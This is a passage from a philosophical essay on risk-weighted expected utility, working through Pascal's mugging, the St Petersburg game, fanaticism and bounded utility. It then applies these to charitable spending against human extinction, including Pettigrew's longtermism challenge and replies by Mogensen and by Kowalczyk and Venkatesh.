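Requiring a larger reward does help the agent if the mugger becomes less believable as he promises more. Suppose that each time he makes the reward 100 times larger, the agent thinks he is 30 times less likely to pay. The expected utility of his offer then more than triples at each step. With r(p) = p², the weight on the reward falls by a factor of 900, so the offer's value falls to a ninth. For this agent, larger promises are worth less if their probability falls faster than one over the square root of the reward, whereas under expected utility it has to fall faster than one over the reward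 itself.

### Threats and promises

The mugger could threaten a vast loss instead. Suppose he will cause a loss of L with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. The worst outcome is −L, and the agent has a 1 − p chance of doing better by L. With r(p) = p², the REU is −L + (1 − p)² × L, or −(2p − p²) × L. When p is small, the loss is weighted at almost exactly twice its probability.

The agent values a gamble as if she played it twice, independently, and got the worse result. A one-in-a-million chance of disaster therefore counts as about two in a million, because either play could go badly, while a one-in-a-million chance of a jackpot counts as one in a trillion, because both plays must go well.

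She will therefore give up 1 unit to avoid a one-in-a-million threat once the threatened loss passes about 500,000, whereas an expected utility maximizer would do so only once it passed a million. At this probability, a threat has about two million times as much weight in her decision as a promise of the same size. The mugger's declining credibility does not protect her if each threat is 100 times worse than the last and 30 times less likely, because the threat's weight in her decision still more than triples each time.

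People often reply to the mugger that paying him might just as easily cause a disaster. If the possible reward and the possible disaster are equal in size and probability, they cancel out under expected utility. Under risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p² and a one-in-a-million chance of each, the reward would have to be 1,999,999 times as large as the disaster for them to cancel out. The agent therefore refuses to pay the mugger, but she would also refuse to do an otherwise harmless favor if she thought it carried the same two remote possibilities.

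This asymmetry depends on the slope of the risk function at its two ends. The slope of p² is 0 at p = 0 and 2 at p = 1. The slope of p³ at p = 1 is 3, so a remote loss gets about three times the weight of its probability. Any convex risk function gives a remote loss at least as much weight as its probability, so a risk-avoidant agent is at least as fanatical about disasters as an expected utility maximizer with the same utilities. The difference between the slopes at the two ends matters a great deal for real spending on remote catastrophes.

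### The St Petersburg game

Unlike the mugger, who offers one enormous prize, the St Petersburg game has infinitely many possible prizes of increasing size. The player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that takes n tosses, she wins 2ⁿ units of utility, so she has a 1/2 chance of 2 units, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. An expected utility maximizer should give up any finite amount to play, and should value the chance to play above every prize the game offers.

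With r(p) = p², the game is worth only 3. The player is sure to win at least 2 units. She has a 1/2 chance of at least 2 more, which has a weight of 1/4 and adds 1/2. She has a 1/4 chance of at least another 4, which has a weight of 1/16 and adds 1/4. Each later step adds half as much as the one before, so all the steps together add 1 to the sure 2.

The risk function tames the game only because the prizes grow slowly enough.

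| Prize after n tosses | EU | REU with r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | infinite | 3 |
| 3ⁿ | infinite | 9 |
| 3.9ⁿ | infinite | 117 |
| 4ⁿ | infinite | infinite |

When the prizes are powers of 4, every step after the first adds 3, so the sum grows without limit. A more cautious risk function would give this game a finite value, but prizes that grow faster still would make the value infinite again. If the player loses 2ⁿ units instead of winning them, r(p) = p² does not keep the value finite. Each of the larger possible losses subtracts nearly 2 from the total, compared with 1 under expected utility.

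Economists met a related problem in cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people actually choose. Like Buchak's theory, it uses weights that depend on rank, but its weighting function is steep near zero, so small chances of large gains count for more than their probabilities. According to *Back to the St. Petersburg Paradox?* (Blavatskyy 2005), the usual versions of the theory do not explain why people would pay so little for the St. Petersburg game. If utility is the money won raised to a power α, and a small probability p is weighted at about p to the power γ, the theory can explain the low price only if α is smaller than γ.

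Each further toss doubles the money and halves the probability, which multiplies the contribution to the total by about 2^(α − γ). The contributions shrink only if α is below γ. Tversky and Kahneman's estimates for gains were about 0.88 for α and 0.61 for γ, so each contribution is about a fifth larger than the last. An agent with r(p) = p² and utility linear in money has α = 1 and γ = 2, so each contribution is about half the last. Changing the prizes to 4ⁿ has the same effect as raising her α to 2, and the contributions then no longer shrink.

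A steep weighting function can create a paradox where expected utility theory has none. Rieger and Wang (2006), in *Cumulative prospect theory and the St. Petersburg paradox*, found that a lottery with a finite expected value can have an infinite subjective value under prospect theory, even when the value function is concave. With the risk-inclined function r(p) = √p and prizes of 1.5ⁿ, for example, the expected utility is 3, but each term in the REU sum is about 6% larger than the one before, so the total is infinite. This can't happen if the function's slope at zero is finite, because the function then never magnifies a probability by more than a fixed factor. But a finite slope does not help with games whose expected utility is already infinite.

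### Beckstead and Thomas's trilemma

Beckstead and Thomas argue that every theory has to accept something unpalatable, so if both of these theories lead to fanaticism, a theory that doesn't will have some other unpalatable implication. They imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, and then keeps offering exchanges that each multiply the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the person has a ticket with a chance of less than one in 10²¹ of giving 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years.

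An agent with r(p) = p² who values every year equally accepts all 50,000 offers, because each one multiplies the REU of her ticket by 10 × 0.999², or about 9.98. The final ticket's chance of working has a weight of only about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, but multiplying the prize by this weight removes fewer than 44 of its 50,000 zeros.

Someone who thinks she should have stopped has two options. She can refuse at least one exchange, no matter how large the new prize is, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. Or she can prefer each ticket to the one before but deny that the last is better than the first, which gives up transitivity. Taking every offer is recklessness, their term for fanaticism.

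Beckstead and Thomas use a raffle to show how timidity differs from ordinary prudence. A golden ticket, drawn with probability 0.1, sets off a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer could alter the mechanism to save 10,000 lives, with a 1% chance that it fails and saves only 999. That looks like a clear improvement. Another change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such changes, the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives with probability 0.099 and otherwise none. A timid theory may imply that this is no better than the original raffle. If so, at least one of the changes was not an improvement, although each multiplied the likely number of lives saved by ten and risked only one more life.

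### Ignoring small chances

Fanaticism requires every positive probability to have positive weight, so one response is to make the risk function flat near zero. Suppose r(p) = 0 for every probability up to one in 100,000. The mugger's one-in-a-million promise is then worthless, whatever he offers. But the agent is also indifferent to a free ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives, which violates the strict part of stochastic dominance. Beckstead and Thomas note that Buchak mentioned a similar idea for the St Petersburg game without endorsing it.

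Other philosophers would ignore improbable outcomes directly. Bradley Monton calls this Nicolausian discounting, after Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a letter in 1714. In its simple form, the rule's results depend on how finely one divides the outcomes. With a probability threshold of one in a billion, a sure year of happy life counts in full as a single outcome. But if one distinguishes a trillion slightly different lengths of life, each has a probability below the threshold, so one ignores them all.

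Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by applying it to the tails of a gamble, meaning its best and worst outcomes up to some small total probability. In their version, called tail discounting, the tails have only infinitesimal weight, so they only break ties. The repaired rule no longer depends on how one describes the outcomes, and it respects dominance. It resembles an extreme form of Buchak's theory, with a risk function that takes infinitesimal values near zero.

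The remaining problem is the threshold. An agent with a threshold of 0.00001 ignores a 0.00001 chance of saving lives, however many it could save, yet she will give up any sure good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one. She would also prefer a chance just above the threshold of improving one life to a chance just below it of improving 10⁸⁰ lives.

Tail discounting raises a further difficulty for a risk-avoidant agent. She cares more than most about the worst outcomes, yet she would have to ignore very unlikely disasters as well as very unlikely jackpots. Beckstead and Thomas mention that one could ignore only the upper tail. This would keep her from being swayed by unlikely promises of vast gains, but she would still be vulnerable to unlikely threats of vast losses.

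### A ceiling and a floor

Bounded utility is a more conventional remedy. Under constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), for example, utility is 1 − e^(−αw), which never exceeds 1, so raising the promised payoff eventually adds almost nothing to the utility of the mugger's offer.

To refuse every one-in-a-million promise in favor of a sure gain of 1 unit, an expected utility maximizer needs a utility ceiling no more than a million units above her present position. A risk-avoidant agent with r(p) = p² can have a ceiling as high as a trillion units. To refuse to pay 1 unit whatever the mugger threatens, each agent also needs a floor, which can be no more than a million units down for the expected utility maximizer and about 500,000 for the risk-avoidant agent. The risk-avoidant agent can therefore value the best outcomes more highly and still resist promises, but she has to limit the badness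 of disasters more severely.

Beckstead and Thomas think a ceiling has strange effects on ordinary gambles. Suppose 10¹⁰ years of happy life is already almost as good as any number of years can be. One coin flip gives 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another gives 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and two hours of misery on tails. A theory with this ceiling favors the first coin flip, because the extra years add almost nothing and the extra hour of misery is a real loss. The function r(p) = p² makes the problem worse, since it gives the misery three times the weight of the happy years. A sufficiently risk-inclined function would reverse the preference, but it would also recommend rash gambles in everyday life.

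The floor may be harder to accept than the ceiling. If enough suffering brings the world near the floor, further suffering hardly matters. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, a theory with a floor can prefer a coin flip that risks a year of suffering for 10⁸⁰ people to one that risks it for 10¹⁰, because if the coin lands the other way, the first flip gives someone one more enjoyable day.

A limit on the total value of the world also makes distant events relevant to local decisions. If enough good things had happened in other galaxies, the world might already be near the limit, and relieving the poverty of a billion people would add almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas find this deeply implausible. The objection has less force against a person who applies the limit only to her own well-being, since distant galaxies do not contribute to it.

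### Accepting fanaticism

Another response is to accept the conclusion. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that rejecting it has four unwelcome consequences. Anyone who rejects it must give up either transitivity or a weak principle about tradeoffs, as with the devil's offers. Their judgments must be either inconsistent across gambles with the same structure or absurdly sensitive to small differences in probability. They must let beliefs about far-off events that nobody can affect alter their practical decisions. They may also have to make judgments that they know they would reject after learning more.

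The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* gives an argument based on the third cost. The argument is easier to follow with moderate numbers. One option, Safe, creates one happy life for certain. Another, Risky, creates 11 with probability 0.1 and otherwise none. A distant planet will have no happy lives if Risky succeeds. If Risky fails, the planet will have from 1 to 10 happy lives, and each of these numbers has an overall probability of 0.09.

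When the lives in both places are counted, Safe gives a total of 1 with probability 0.1 and each total from 2 to 11 with probability 0.09. Risky gives each total from 1 to 10 with probability 0.09 and a total of 11 with probability 0.1. The only difference is that Risky has a 0.01 lower probability of the lowest total and a 0.01 higher probability of the highest, so it stochastically dominates Safe. According to a principle known as separability, events on the planet should make no difference to the choice. If that is right, Risky is also better when one considers Earth alone. With a longer range of totals, the same reasoning applies to arbitrarily small chances.

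An agent with r(p) = p² whose utility is the number of lives can't use this argument, because she violates separability. When she considers only Earth, she values Safe at 1 and Risky at 0.11. When she includes the planet, she values Safe at 4.12 and Risky at 4.22, so her preference switches from Safe to Risky.

Wilkinson's fourth objection can also apply to her. Suppose the number of lives on the planet is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000, whatever happens on Earth. With so much other uncertainty, Risky adds little to the spread of the totals, and she prefers it by about 0.09. But if she learned the exact number, whatever it was, she would prefer Safe by 0.89. REU therefore leads to fanaticism and is still open to two of the objections that Wilkinson raises against people who reject fanaticism. Neither objection applies to an expected utility maximizer with the same utilities.

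Still, the argument's premises are open to doubt, because *Tiny probabilities of great value* shows that dominance and separability contradict each other once games can have infinitely many outcomes. Suppose Earth and the planet each receive 2ⁿ happy lives, where n is the number of dime tosses needed to get the first heads. Under a second scheme, a penny toss determines which place receives a single life, and the other receives 2 × 2ⁿ − 1. Each place then has a 1/2 chance of 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7 and so on, which is one life fewer at each probability than under the first scheme. Dominance makes the second scheme worse for each place, and separability then makes it worse overall. Yet the two places together receive 2 × 2ⁿ lives under either scheme.

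Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the case for fanaticism. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that some of the arguments for fanaticism count only against its less plausible alternatives, and that the others raise difficulties for fanatics too. Kowalczyk, in *Saving Fanaticism*, defends a version limited to rescuing people, which he thinks is compatible with some forms of risk aversion and small-probability discounting. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes the intermediate position that rationality permits a range of attitudes to extreme risks and rules out only the most comprehensive forms of fanaticism and its opposite. This seems the most reasonable reading of the dispute, since both sides have implausible results and adopting a risk function does not settle which is right.

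### Weights that depend on the stakes

The risk function still leaves the agent vulnerable to the mugger because it depends only on probabilities. Armendt's complaint about trivial and terrible stakes applies here too, since the agent can't become more cautious just because a prize is enormous.

Williamson and Bottomley (2024), in *Rational risk‐aversion*, object to both theories on this ground, since neither allows someone's attitude to risk to differ between loose change and millions of dollars. They also object that REU violates betweenness, an axiom they consider compelling. It requires that someone who is indifferent between two options is also indifferent between either option and a lottery over the two.

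With r(p) = p², the agent is indifferent between a sure 1 and a one-in-a-million chance of 10¹². If a fair coin determines which of them she gets, she has about a 50% chance of at least 1, which adds 0.25, and a one-in-two-million chance of 10¹², which adds another 0.25. The combination is worth 0.5, although each option is worth 1. A defender of Buchak can reply that the coin creates a new gamble in which nothing is guaranteed, so a person who cares about the worst case has reason to dislike it. This reply explains the preference but won't persuade anyone who sees no reason to give something up to avoid a random choice between equally good options.

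Williamson and Bottomley favor weighted-linear utility theory, an older theory from economics that they reinterpret as an account of rational choice. Each outcome has a weight, w, that depends on how good the outcome is and not on its rank. The value of a gamble is

(p₁w₁u₁ + p₂w₂u₂ + … + pₙwₙuₙ) / (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + … + pₙwₙ)

This formula satisfies betweenness, because the value of a coin flip between two gambles of equal value is a weighted average of two equal numbers. It also lets the agent's caution depend on the stakes. For utilities of zero and above, let w = 1/(1 + u), so that better outcomes have less weight. A coin flip between 0 and 0.1 is worth about 48% of the better outcome, and one between 0 and 100 is worth about 1% of it. Risk-weighted expected utility with r(p) = p² gives 25% in both cases.

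With these weights, the agent rejects the mugger's promise, because a one-in-a-million chance of a prize is never worth more than about a millionth of a unit, however large the prize. But this brings back a ceiling, since a prize's utility times its weight never exceeds 1. The agent ranks gambles exactly as an expected utility maximizer with the bounded utility function u/(1 + u) would. Other weights give rankings that no expected utility maximizer could have, but they prevent fanaticism about gains only if utility times weight has a ceiling. And if worse outcomes get greater weight, an unlikely disaster counts for more than it would by probability alone, so the agent still gives in to a large enough threat.

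### Infinite weight on the worst outcome

Easwaran keeps Buchak's dependence on rank and removes the upper limit on the weights. In one of his examples, the risk function is R(p) = −ln(1 − p), which starts at 0 and rises to infinity as p approaches 1. The worst outcome of a gamble then has infinite weight. When two gambles have different worst outcomes, the agent compares only those and chooses the gamble with the better one. If the worst outcomes are equal, she ignores them and compares the rest with finite weights.

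This agent refuses every promise that would require her to give up a sure good, even though her utility has no ceiling and she respects stochastic dominance. However, she is extremely averse to remote losses, even small ones. She would take a sure 1 over a gamble that yields a trillion but has one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of yielding 0.99. Her preferences therefore violate two of Buchak's axioms, including small event continuity, which requires a preference between two gambles to stay the same when a bad outcome is added to one of them at a low enough probability.

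Some remote disaster is usually possible whatever one does. When two options risk the same disaster, this agent compares how likely each makes it. Suppose the alternative outcome is G units better than the disaster. A gamble with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster is then worth 13.8 × G, and one with a one-in-ten-million chance is worth 16.1 × G. She will accept the tenfold increase in risk only if it raises G by more than a sixth. With r(p) = p², raising G by less than two millionths would be enough. Easwaran's other example of such a function, R(p) = tan(πp/2), is stricter and requires G to be about ten times as large.

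The agent also becomes fanatical about gains again once the worst outcomes are equal. Suppose the mugger's victim would have to give up an even chance of 1 unit or nothing, instead of a sure unit. Both options can now end in nothing, so she ignores that outcome. With Easwaran's logarithmic function, she prefers a one-in-a-million chance of the prize once it exceeds about 693,000 units, not much more than the 500,000 an expected utility maximizer would require. An agent with r(p) = p² would require 250 billion.

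## Spending to prevent human extinction

Some charities, such as those that hand out mosquito nets, will almost certainly do a little good. Others slightly change the odds of something enormous, such as a nuclear war. With r(p) = p², an unlikely loss gets a weight of about twice its probability and an unlikely gain gets almost no weight, so a risk-avoidant donor may rank these charities very differently from an expected utility maximizer. In 2023, Buchak compared three kinds of program for a donor who wants only to do the most good. Utility here measures how good the world is, regardless of the donor's tastes.

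### Insurance and lottery tickets

In Buchak's model, a massively bad event such as nuclear war has a utility of −100, a massively good event such as the settlement of other galaxies has a utility of 100, and the utility is 0 if neither happens. A steady improvement program adds slightly more than 1 unit of utility if neither event happens. Existential insurance lowers the probability of the bad event by 0.01. Buchak's examples are campaigns against nuclear weapons and precautions against pandemics. An existential lottery ticket raises the probability of the good event by 0.01, as a plan to settle Mars might.

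Each program adds 1 to the expected utility of the world, so an expected utility maximizer is indifferent between them. If the bad event and the good event each have a 5% chance, and r(p) = p², the world has an REU of −100 + 0.95² × 100 + 0.05² × 100 = −9.5 before anyone donates. Insurance raises the 0.95 to 0.96, which increases the REU to −7.59. The lottery ticket raises the 0.05 to 0.06, which increases it only to −9.39. Steady improvement adds 1.11 units to the ordinary case, which has a weight of 0.95² − 0.05² = 0.9, so the REU rises to about −8.5.

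| Program | Gain in EU | Gain in REU, r(p) = p² | Gain in REU, r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | 1 | 1.91 | 0.51 |
| Steady improvement | 1 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| Lottery ticket | 1 | 0.11 | 2.13 |

According to Buchak, every strictly convex risk function ranks the programs in the order shown in the third column, and every strictly concave one reverses that order. Risk-avoidant donors prefer the program that works like insurance, while risk-inclined donors prefer the one that works like a lottery ticket. Buchak finds it surprising that neither kind of donor ranks the steady program first, since people often think of cautious donors as giving to whatever is sure to work.

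The comparison assumes that the programs are equally good on average, which is rarely true of real programs. A large enough difference in effectiveness would change the order. Steady improvement would have to do 1.91 times as much good to match the insurance, and the lottery ticket would have to raise the chance of the good event by 9.7 percentage points instead of one.

The result also depends on the donor evaluating the whole world, including the dangers it already faces. Buchak notes that some people may care instead about the difference their own money makes. For such a donor, insurance is a 1% chance of adding 100 units, which has an REU of 0.01, the same as the lottery ticket. Steady improvement is a 90% chance of adding 1.11 units, which has an REU of 0.90. So the same risk function can favor nuclear disarmament if the donor wants to avoid a bad world, or mosquito nets if the donor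 wants to avoid a wasted donation.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

It is hard to say whether a campaign against nuclear weapons lowers the chance of war by one percentage point or a tenth of a point. Economists call this uncertainty ambiguity, and many people dislike it even when they don't mind ordinary risk. Buchak represents it with a rule called α-maximin. The donor considers a range of probabilities instead of a single figure, works out a program's highest and lowest possible values within that range, and takes a weighted average of the two. She is ambiguity-averse if the lowest value gets more than half the weight.

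Suppose that insurance and the lottery ticket each change a probability by between 0.005 and 0.015, and that the donor gives three quarters of the weight to the lowest value and one quarter to the highest. If she is otherwise an expected utility maximizer, each program is worth between 0.5 and 1.5 to her, and she values it at 0.75. Steady improvement, whose effects she knows, is still worth 1, so she ranks it first.

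Buchak shows that one can combine the two attitudes by calculating REU under each probability in the range. With r(p) = p², insurance is worth between 0.95 and 2.87, averaging 1.43, and again ranks first. The lottery ticket is worth 0.08. But if the insurance might lower the chance of disaster by anywhere from 0 to 0.02, its value drops to 0.96, just below that of steady improvement. A cautious donor therefore has a reason to prefer well-understood health programs to preventing catastrophes, but that reason comes from her dislike of unknown probabilities, not from her risk function.

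### Pettigrew's challenge to longtermism

Buchak's insurance protects against the worst outcome in her model, but Pettigrew points out that human extinction may not be the worst outcome possible. His target is longtermism, the view that our most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and that this future is good. Longtermists usually argue that preventing extinction does more expected good than anything else, because so many happy people could live in the next billion years. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022), Pettigrew keeps their view of what is good but replaces expected utility with REU.

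He considers four possible futures. One unit of utility is a year of human life at an extraordinary level of pleasure. In both long futures, ten billion people are alive at any time for a billion years.

| Future | Utility | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

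A donor can keep her money or give it to one of two imaginary charities. The Happy Future Fund lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works for a peaceful and painless end to humanity, raises it by the same amount. The probabilities of the other three outcomes rise or fall in proportion. Giving to the Happy Future Fund therefore makes the long miserable future more likely as well as the long happy one.

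Pettigrew defends this link in an earlier paper, *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (2022). People who try to secure a long and happy future may make it long but not happy, and some of their methods could help make it miserable. For instance, virologists who create dangerous viruses to prepare for them might give someone the means to hold whole societies to ransom.

A donation to the Happy Future Fund has three effects, shown here in millions of units.

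| Effect of the donation | Change in EU | Change in REU, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| Long happy future more likely | +1,010 | +0.02 |
| Middling future more likely | +1 | +2 |
| Long miserable future more likely | −10 | −20 |
| Total | +1,001 | −18 |

The expected utility maximizer gives to the Happy Future Fund. The risk-avoidant agent would rather keep her money than do that, but she would most like to give it to the Quiet End Foundation, which by her calculation adds 18 million units of utility. She values the future as if it were drawn twice and humanity got the worse draw. The probability that both draws are long and happy is one in ten billion, while the probability that at least one is long and miserable is about two in ten million. So although the happy future is a hundred times more likely than the miserable one, she gives it only a two-thousandth as much weight.

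Pettigrew uses risk functions of the form r(p) = pᵏ and reports the same ranking whenever k is above 1.5, though with his figures the ranking changes at about k = 1.41. An agent with k = 1.5 is not extremely cautious. If they valued each new bird species equally, they would value a 50% chance of seeing 100 new species as much as a certainty of seeing 35.

He also finds that the result holds whatever the initial probability of extinction, and for donations that change that probability by more or less than he supposes. The result can reverse if art, science and other achievements make the long happy future better than its pleasures alone would. When k = 1.5, it reverses if they make that future about three times as good, but when k = 2 they would have to make it about 900 times as good.

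The verdict is more sensitive to the probabilities of the two long futures. With r(p) = p² and everything else as before, the Happy Future Fund ranks first if the chance of the long miserable future is below about 1 in 100 million, or if the chance of the long happy one is above about 3 in 10,000. A longtermist could also say that both are much more likely than Pettigrew supposes. If the happy future remains a hundred times more likely than the miserable one, the agent prefers to preserve humanity once the happy future's chance exceeds about 1%. Nobody can estimate these probabilities to within a factor of ten, so the model shows that a risk-avoidant agent might favor extinction, but not that she should.

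Pettigrew presents the argument as a challenge to longtermists, not as a recommendation to give to the Quiet End Foundation. He expects many readers to conclude that something is wrong with the longtermist's theory of value or with judging acts only by their consequences, but he is agnostic about which conclusion to draw. At the end of the earlier paper, he says he has not found a mistake in the argument but still hopes there is one.

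### Where extinction ranks

Pettigrew and Buchak use the same decision theory but reach opposite conclusions about preventing catastrophe. Pettigrew notes that Buchak applied her theory to this subject in a 2019 lecture. She concluded that one should spend a fixed sum on preventing extinction rather than on improving the health of people alive today, but should spend it on their health rather than on making a wonderful future more likely.

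Buchak and Pettigrew disagree because extinction has a different rank in each model. In Buchak's comparison, the catastrophe is the worst outcome, so preventing it moves probability away from the bottom, where a convex risk function gives it the most weight. In Pettigrew's model, extinction ranks in the middle, with a far worse outcome below it, and preventing extinction moves a little probability to that worst outcome.

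Removing the long miserable future from Pettigrew's model and adding its tiny probability to the middling future makes extinction the worst outcome. Donating to the Happy Future Fund then raises REU by 2 million units, and the risk-avoidant agent agrees with the longtermist.

She still values the donation far less than an expected utility maximizer does, who puts its value at about 1,011 million. Nearly all of that value comes from the long happy future, which for her is a lottery ticket. She values the donation almost entirely because it improves the chance of a middling future, which makes it insurance against losing that future. Preventing extinction is therefore both insurance and a lottery ticket, and if misery is possible, it also exposes humanity to a new risk. Longtermists who argue from the vast number of happy people yet to be born are relying on a benefit that a risk-avoidant agent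 almost ignores.

Whether some futures are worse than having no future depends on the utilities, not on the risk function. With r(p) = p², the Happy Future Fund would rank first again if the long miserable future were less than about a tenth as bad as Pettigrew assumes. A high enough floor on how bad a world can be would have this effect.

### Caution on behalf of other people

This may apply even to a donor who is not risk-avoidant herself, because donations to prevent extinction mainly affect other people. Buchak asks whether a donor should use her own attitude to risk, the attitudes of those she affects, or an attitude that morality prescribes for everyone.

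Buchak had already proposed an answer for decisions about individuals. Under her Risk Principle, we should use another person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume that he is as risk-avoidant as a reasonable person can be. *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) gives the example of a driver who finds that the seatbelts in the back of her car are broken. She needs her passengers' permission to drive them without seatbelts, but she doesn't need their permission to fix the belts and arrive late, even if they would all have preferred to take the risk. Tastes have no such default, so someone who buys ice cream for a friend can choose chocolate or vanilla on the slightest evidence of what the friend prefers.

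Buchak tentatively suggests that it is reasonable to care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half. The function r(p) = p² gives a ratio of three to one, which is well within this limit, but caring only about the worst outcome exceeds it.

Buchak concludes that policies whose largest effects fall on future people should be very risk-avoidant, since nobody knows how those people will feel about risk. In her climate example, unrestricted industry gives future people a 5% chance of a disaster with a utility of −10,000 and otherwise a utility of 500. Limits on emissions reduce the chance of disaster to 1% but give them a utility of 0 otherwise. Unrestricted industry has the higher expected utility (−25 versus −100). With r(p) = p², the limits have the higher risk-weighted expected utility (−199 versus about −524).

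Pettigrew uses a modified version of this principle to extend his argument to donors who are not risk-avoidant. He imagines a mountaineer who leads seven others on a rope and must decide, without consulting them, whether to climb a dangerous section. All eight agree on the probability and value of each outcome, but five would go on and three would turn back. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, which suggests that the preferences of a group's more risk-avoidant members deserve extra weight when a decision could harm everyone in the group.

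Pettigrew thinks Buchak's principle is too strict, because it would forbid a risk even if there were only a one-in-a-million chance that the other person would object. His own rule would be based on the evidence about people's attitudes to risk, lean toward the cautious ones, and apply only where someone might suffer harm. It would therefore not stop a traveler from choosing a holiday that might be merely good over one that is certain to be very good. Since most people today seem to be risk-averse, and future people probably will be too, Pettigrew argues that this rule may require every donor to favor the Quiet End Foundation.

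The rule's effect depends on how one combines people's attitudes to risk. Pettigrew leaves this open but suggests, as an illustration, a weighted average of everyone's risk functions that gives more weight to the more cautious. On his own figures, this average would usually favor spending to prevent extinction. The REU of a gamble under an average of several risk functions is the average of its REUs under each. A donation to the Happy Future Fund is worth −18 million to people with r(p) = p² and +1,001 million to expected utility maximizers, so the average is negative only if the expected utility maximizers have less than 2% of the weight. Buchak's stricter principle avoids this problem because it assumes the most cautious reasonable attitude for everyone whose attitude is unknown.

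### Why defer to someone else's attitude?

Buchak admits that she doesn't know why caution should be the default. Someone who ends up badly off can complain that we took too great a risk for him, but someone who ends up well off apparently can't complain that we failed to make the good outcome even better. She supports her principle by pointing out that it seems to fit our practices.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that it does. They think a more natural explanation of the climbing case is that the leader should not expose people to a significant risk of harm without their consent. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing the patient's attitude to risk. They add that one could treat everyone's possible complaints equally, for example by averaging the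 reasonable attitudes to risk.

They also question whether we should defer to other people's risk attitudes at all. Buchak holds that a person's risk function is only a judgment about how to pursue her goals. If so, someone looking after her interests has little reason to adopt it, unless he is her legal proxy or elected representative. If her risk function is also part of what is good for her, a different problem arises when a decision affects two people.

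Suppose Ann and Bob both have the Allais preferences, and a policymaker must choose how to share out the winnings from a lottery with 100 tickets.

| Policy | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Ann $1m, Bob $0 | Ann $1m, Bob $5m | Ann $1m, Bob $0 |
| Second | Ann $1m, Bob $0 | Ann $5m, Bob $1m | Ann $0, Bob $1m |

The first policy gives Ann gamble A from the Allais choices and Bob gamble C. The second gives Ann B and Bob D. Both of them therefore prefer the first. But whichever ticket is drawn, the two policies pay out the same prizes, though Ann and Bob may swap them. An impartial policymaker who cares only about outcomes should therefore be indifferent between the policies. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh conclude that a person's attitude to risk is probably not part of her interests.

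Mogensen (2024) uses a similar case against Pettigrew in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*. If respect for people's attitudes to risk is the reason to be cautious on their behalf, it should also be a reason to choose the first policy, which both people want. That result follows only if we work out what each gamble is worth to each person and then add up those values. Pettigrew instead adds up everyone's welfare within each outcome and then applies a single risk function to the totals, which makes the policies equal. He can't easily switch methods, because his argument addresses utilitarians, who judge acts by their outcomes.

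Pettigrew replied to an earlier draft in *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023). According to Mogensen, the reply is that the only thing a donor has to justify to the people she affects is her choice of risk function. She can rely on utilitarianism for what is good and on the evidence for what is probable, but neither settles how cautious she should be, so she has to consider other people's attitudes to risk. Mogensen answers that a utilitarian who finds several risk functions equally rational has no moral reason to prefer the one that other people share. Any such reason must come from an ideal of respect, and that ideal would hardly allow her to choose the second policy when Ann and Bob both want the first. This answer is persuasive against Pettigrew's claim that every utilitarian must be cautious, but it doesn't address his argument about donors who are risk-avoidant themselves.

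### People who may never exist

Decisions about extinction also determine who will live. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh illustrate the difficulty this creates with a woman who can have a child in her twenties or her thirties. A child born in her twenties would have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life and would grow up to be risk-avoidant. A child born in her thirties would be a different person, who would be certain to have a satisfactory life and would be inclined to take risks. Whichever child she has, that child's attitude to risk implies that she should have made the other choice.

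A parent might evaluate each option using the risk attitude of the child it would produce. But suppose the only choice is where to live, and any child would have an even chance of a happy life, worth 10, or an unhappy one, worth 0. A quiet suburb would add 0.5 to the value of either life and make the child risk-avoidant, while a city center would make the child risk-inclined. If the child's risk function is r(p) = p² in the suburb and r(p) = √p in the city, the suburb is worth 3 and the city 7.1. The parent would have to choose the city, even though the suburb offers the child the same chances of slightly better lives.

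Mogensen's more basic objection is that respecting someone's attitude to risk requires knowing what a gamble is worth to her, which depends on her level of welfare in every possible outcome. She has no level of welfare in outcomes where she is never born, so the gamble's worth to her can't be calculated. Giving nonexistence a welfare of zero would avoid this problem, but Mogensen finds it incredible that people who don't exist have any level of welfare. Counting only the people who will exist whatever happens would also avoid it, but would leave out nearly everyone in the long-run future.

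Pettigrew anticipates part of this difficulty. He argues that if each possible population would reject a risk on its own behalf, one should reject it even without knowing which population will exist. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh doubt that every possible population would be risk-avoidant enough. People in a long happy future, for example, might lose the caution that scarcity encouraged. Pettigrew also considers this possibility, and replies that these bolder people would be the lucky ones, so those who stand to suffer should get even more weight. He gives a reason to favor the unlucky, but doesn't explain how to assess a gamble for someone who may never be born.

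### Reducing the risk of misery directly

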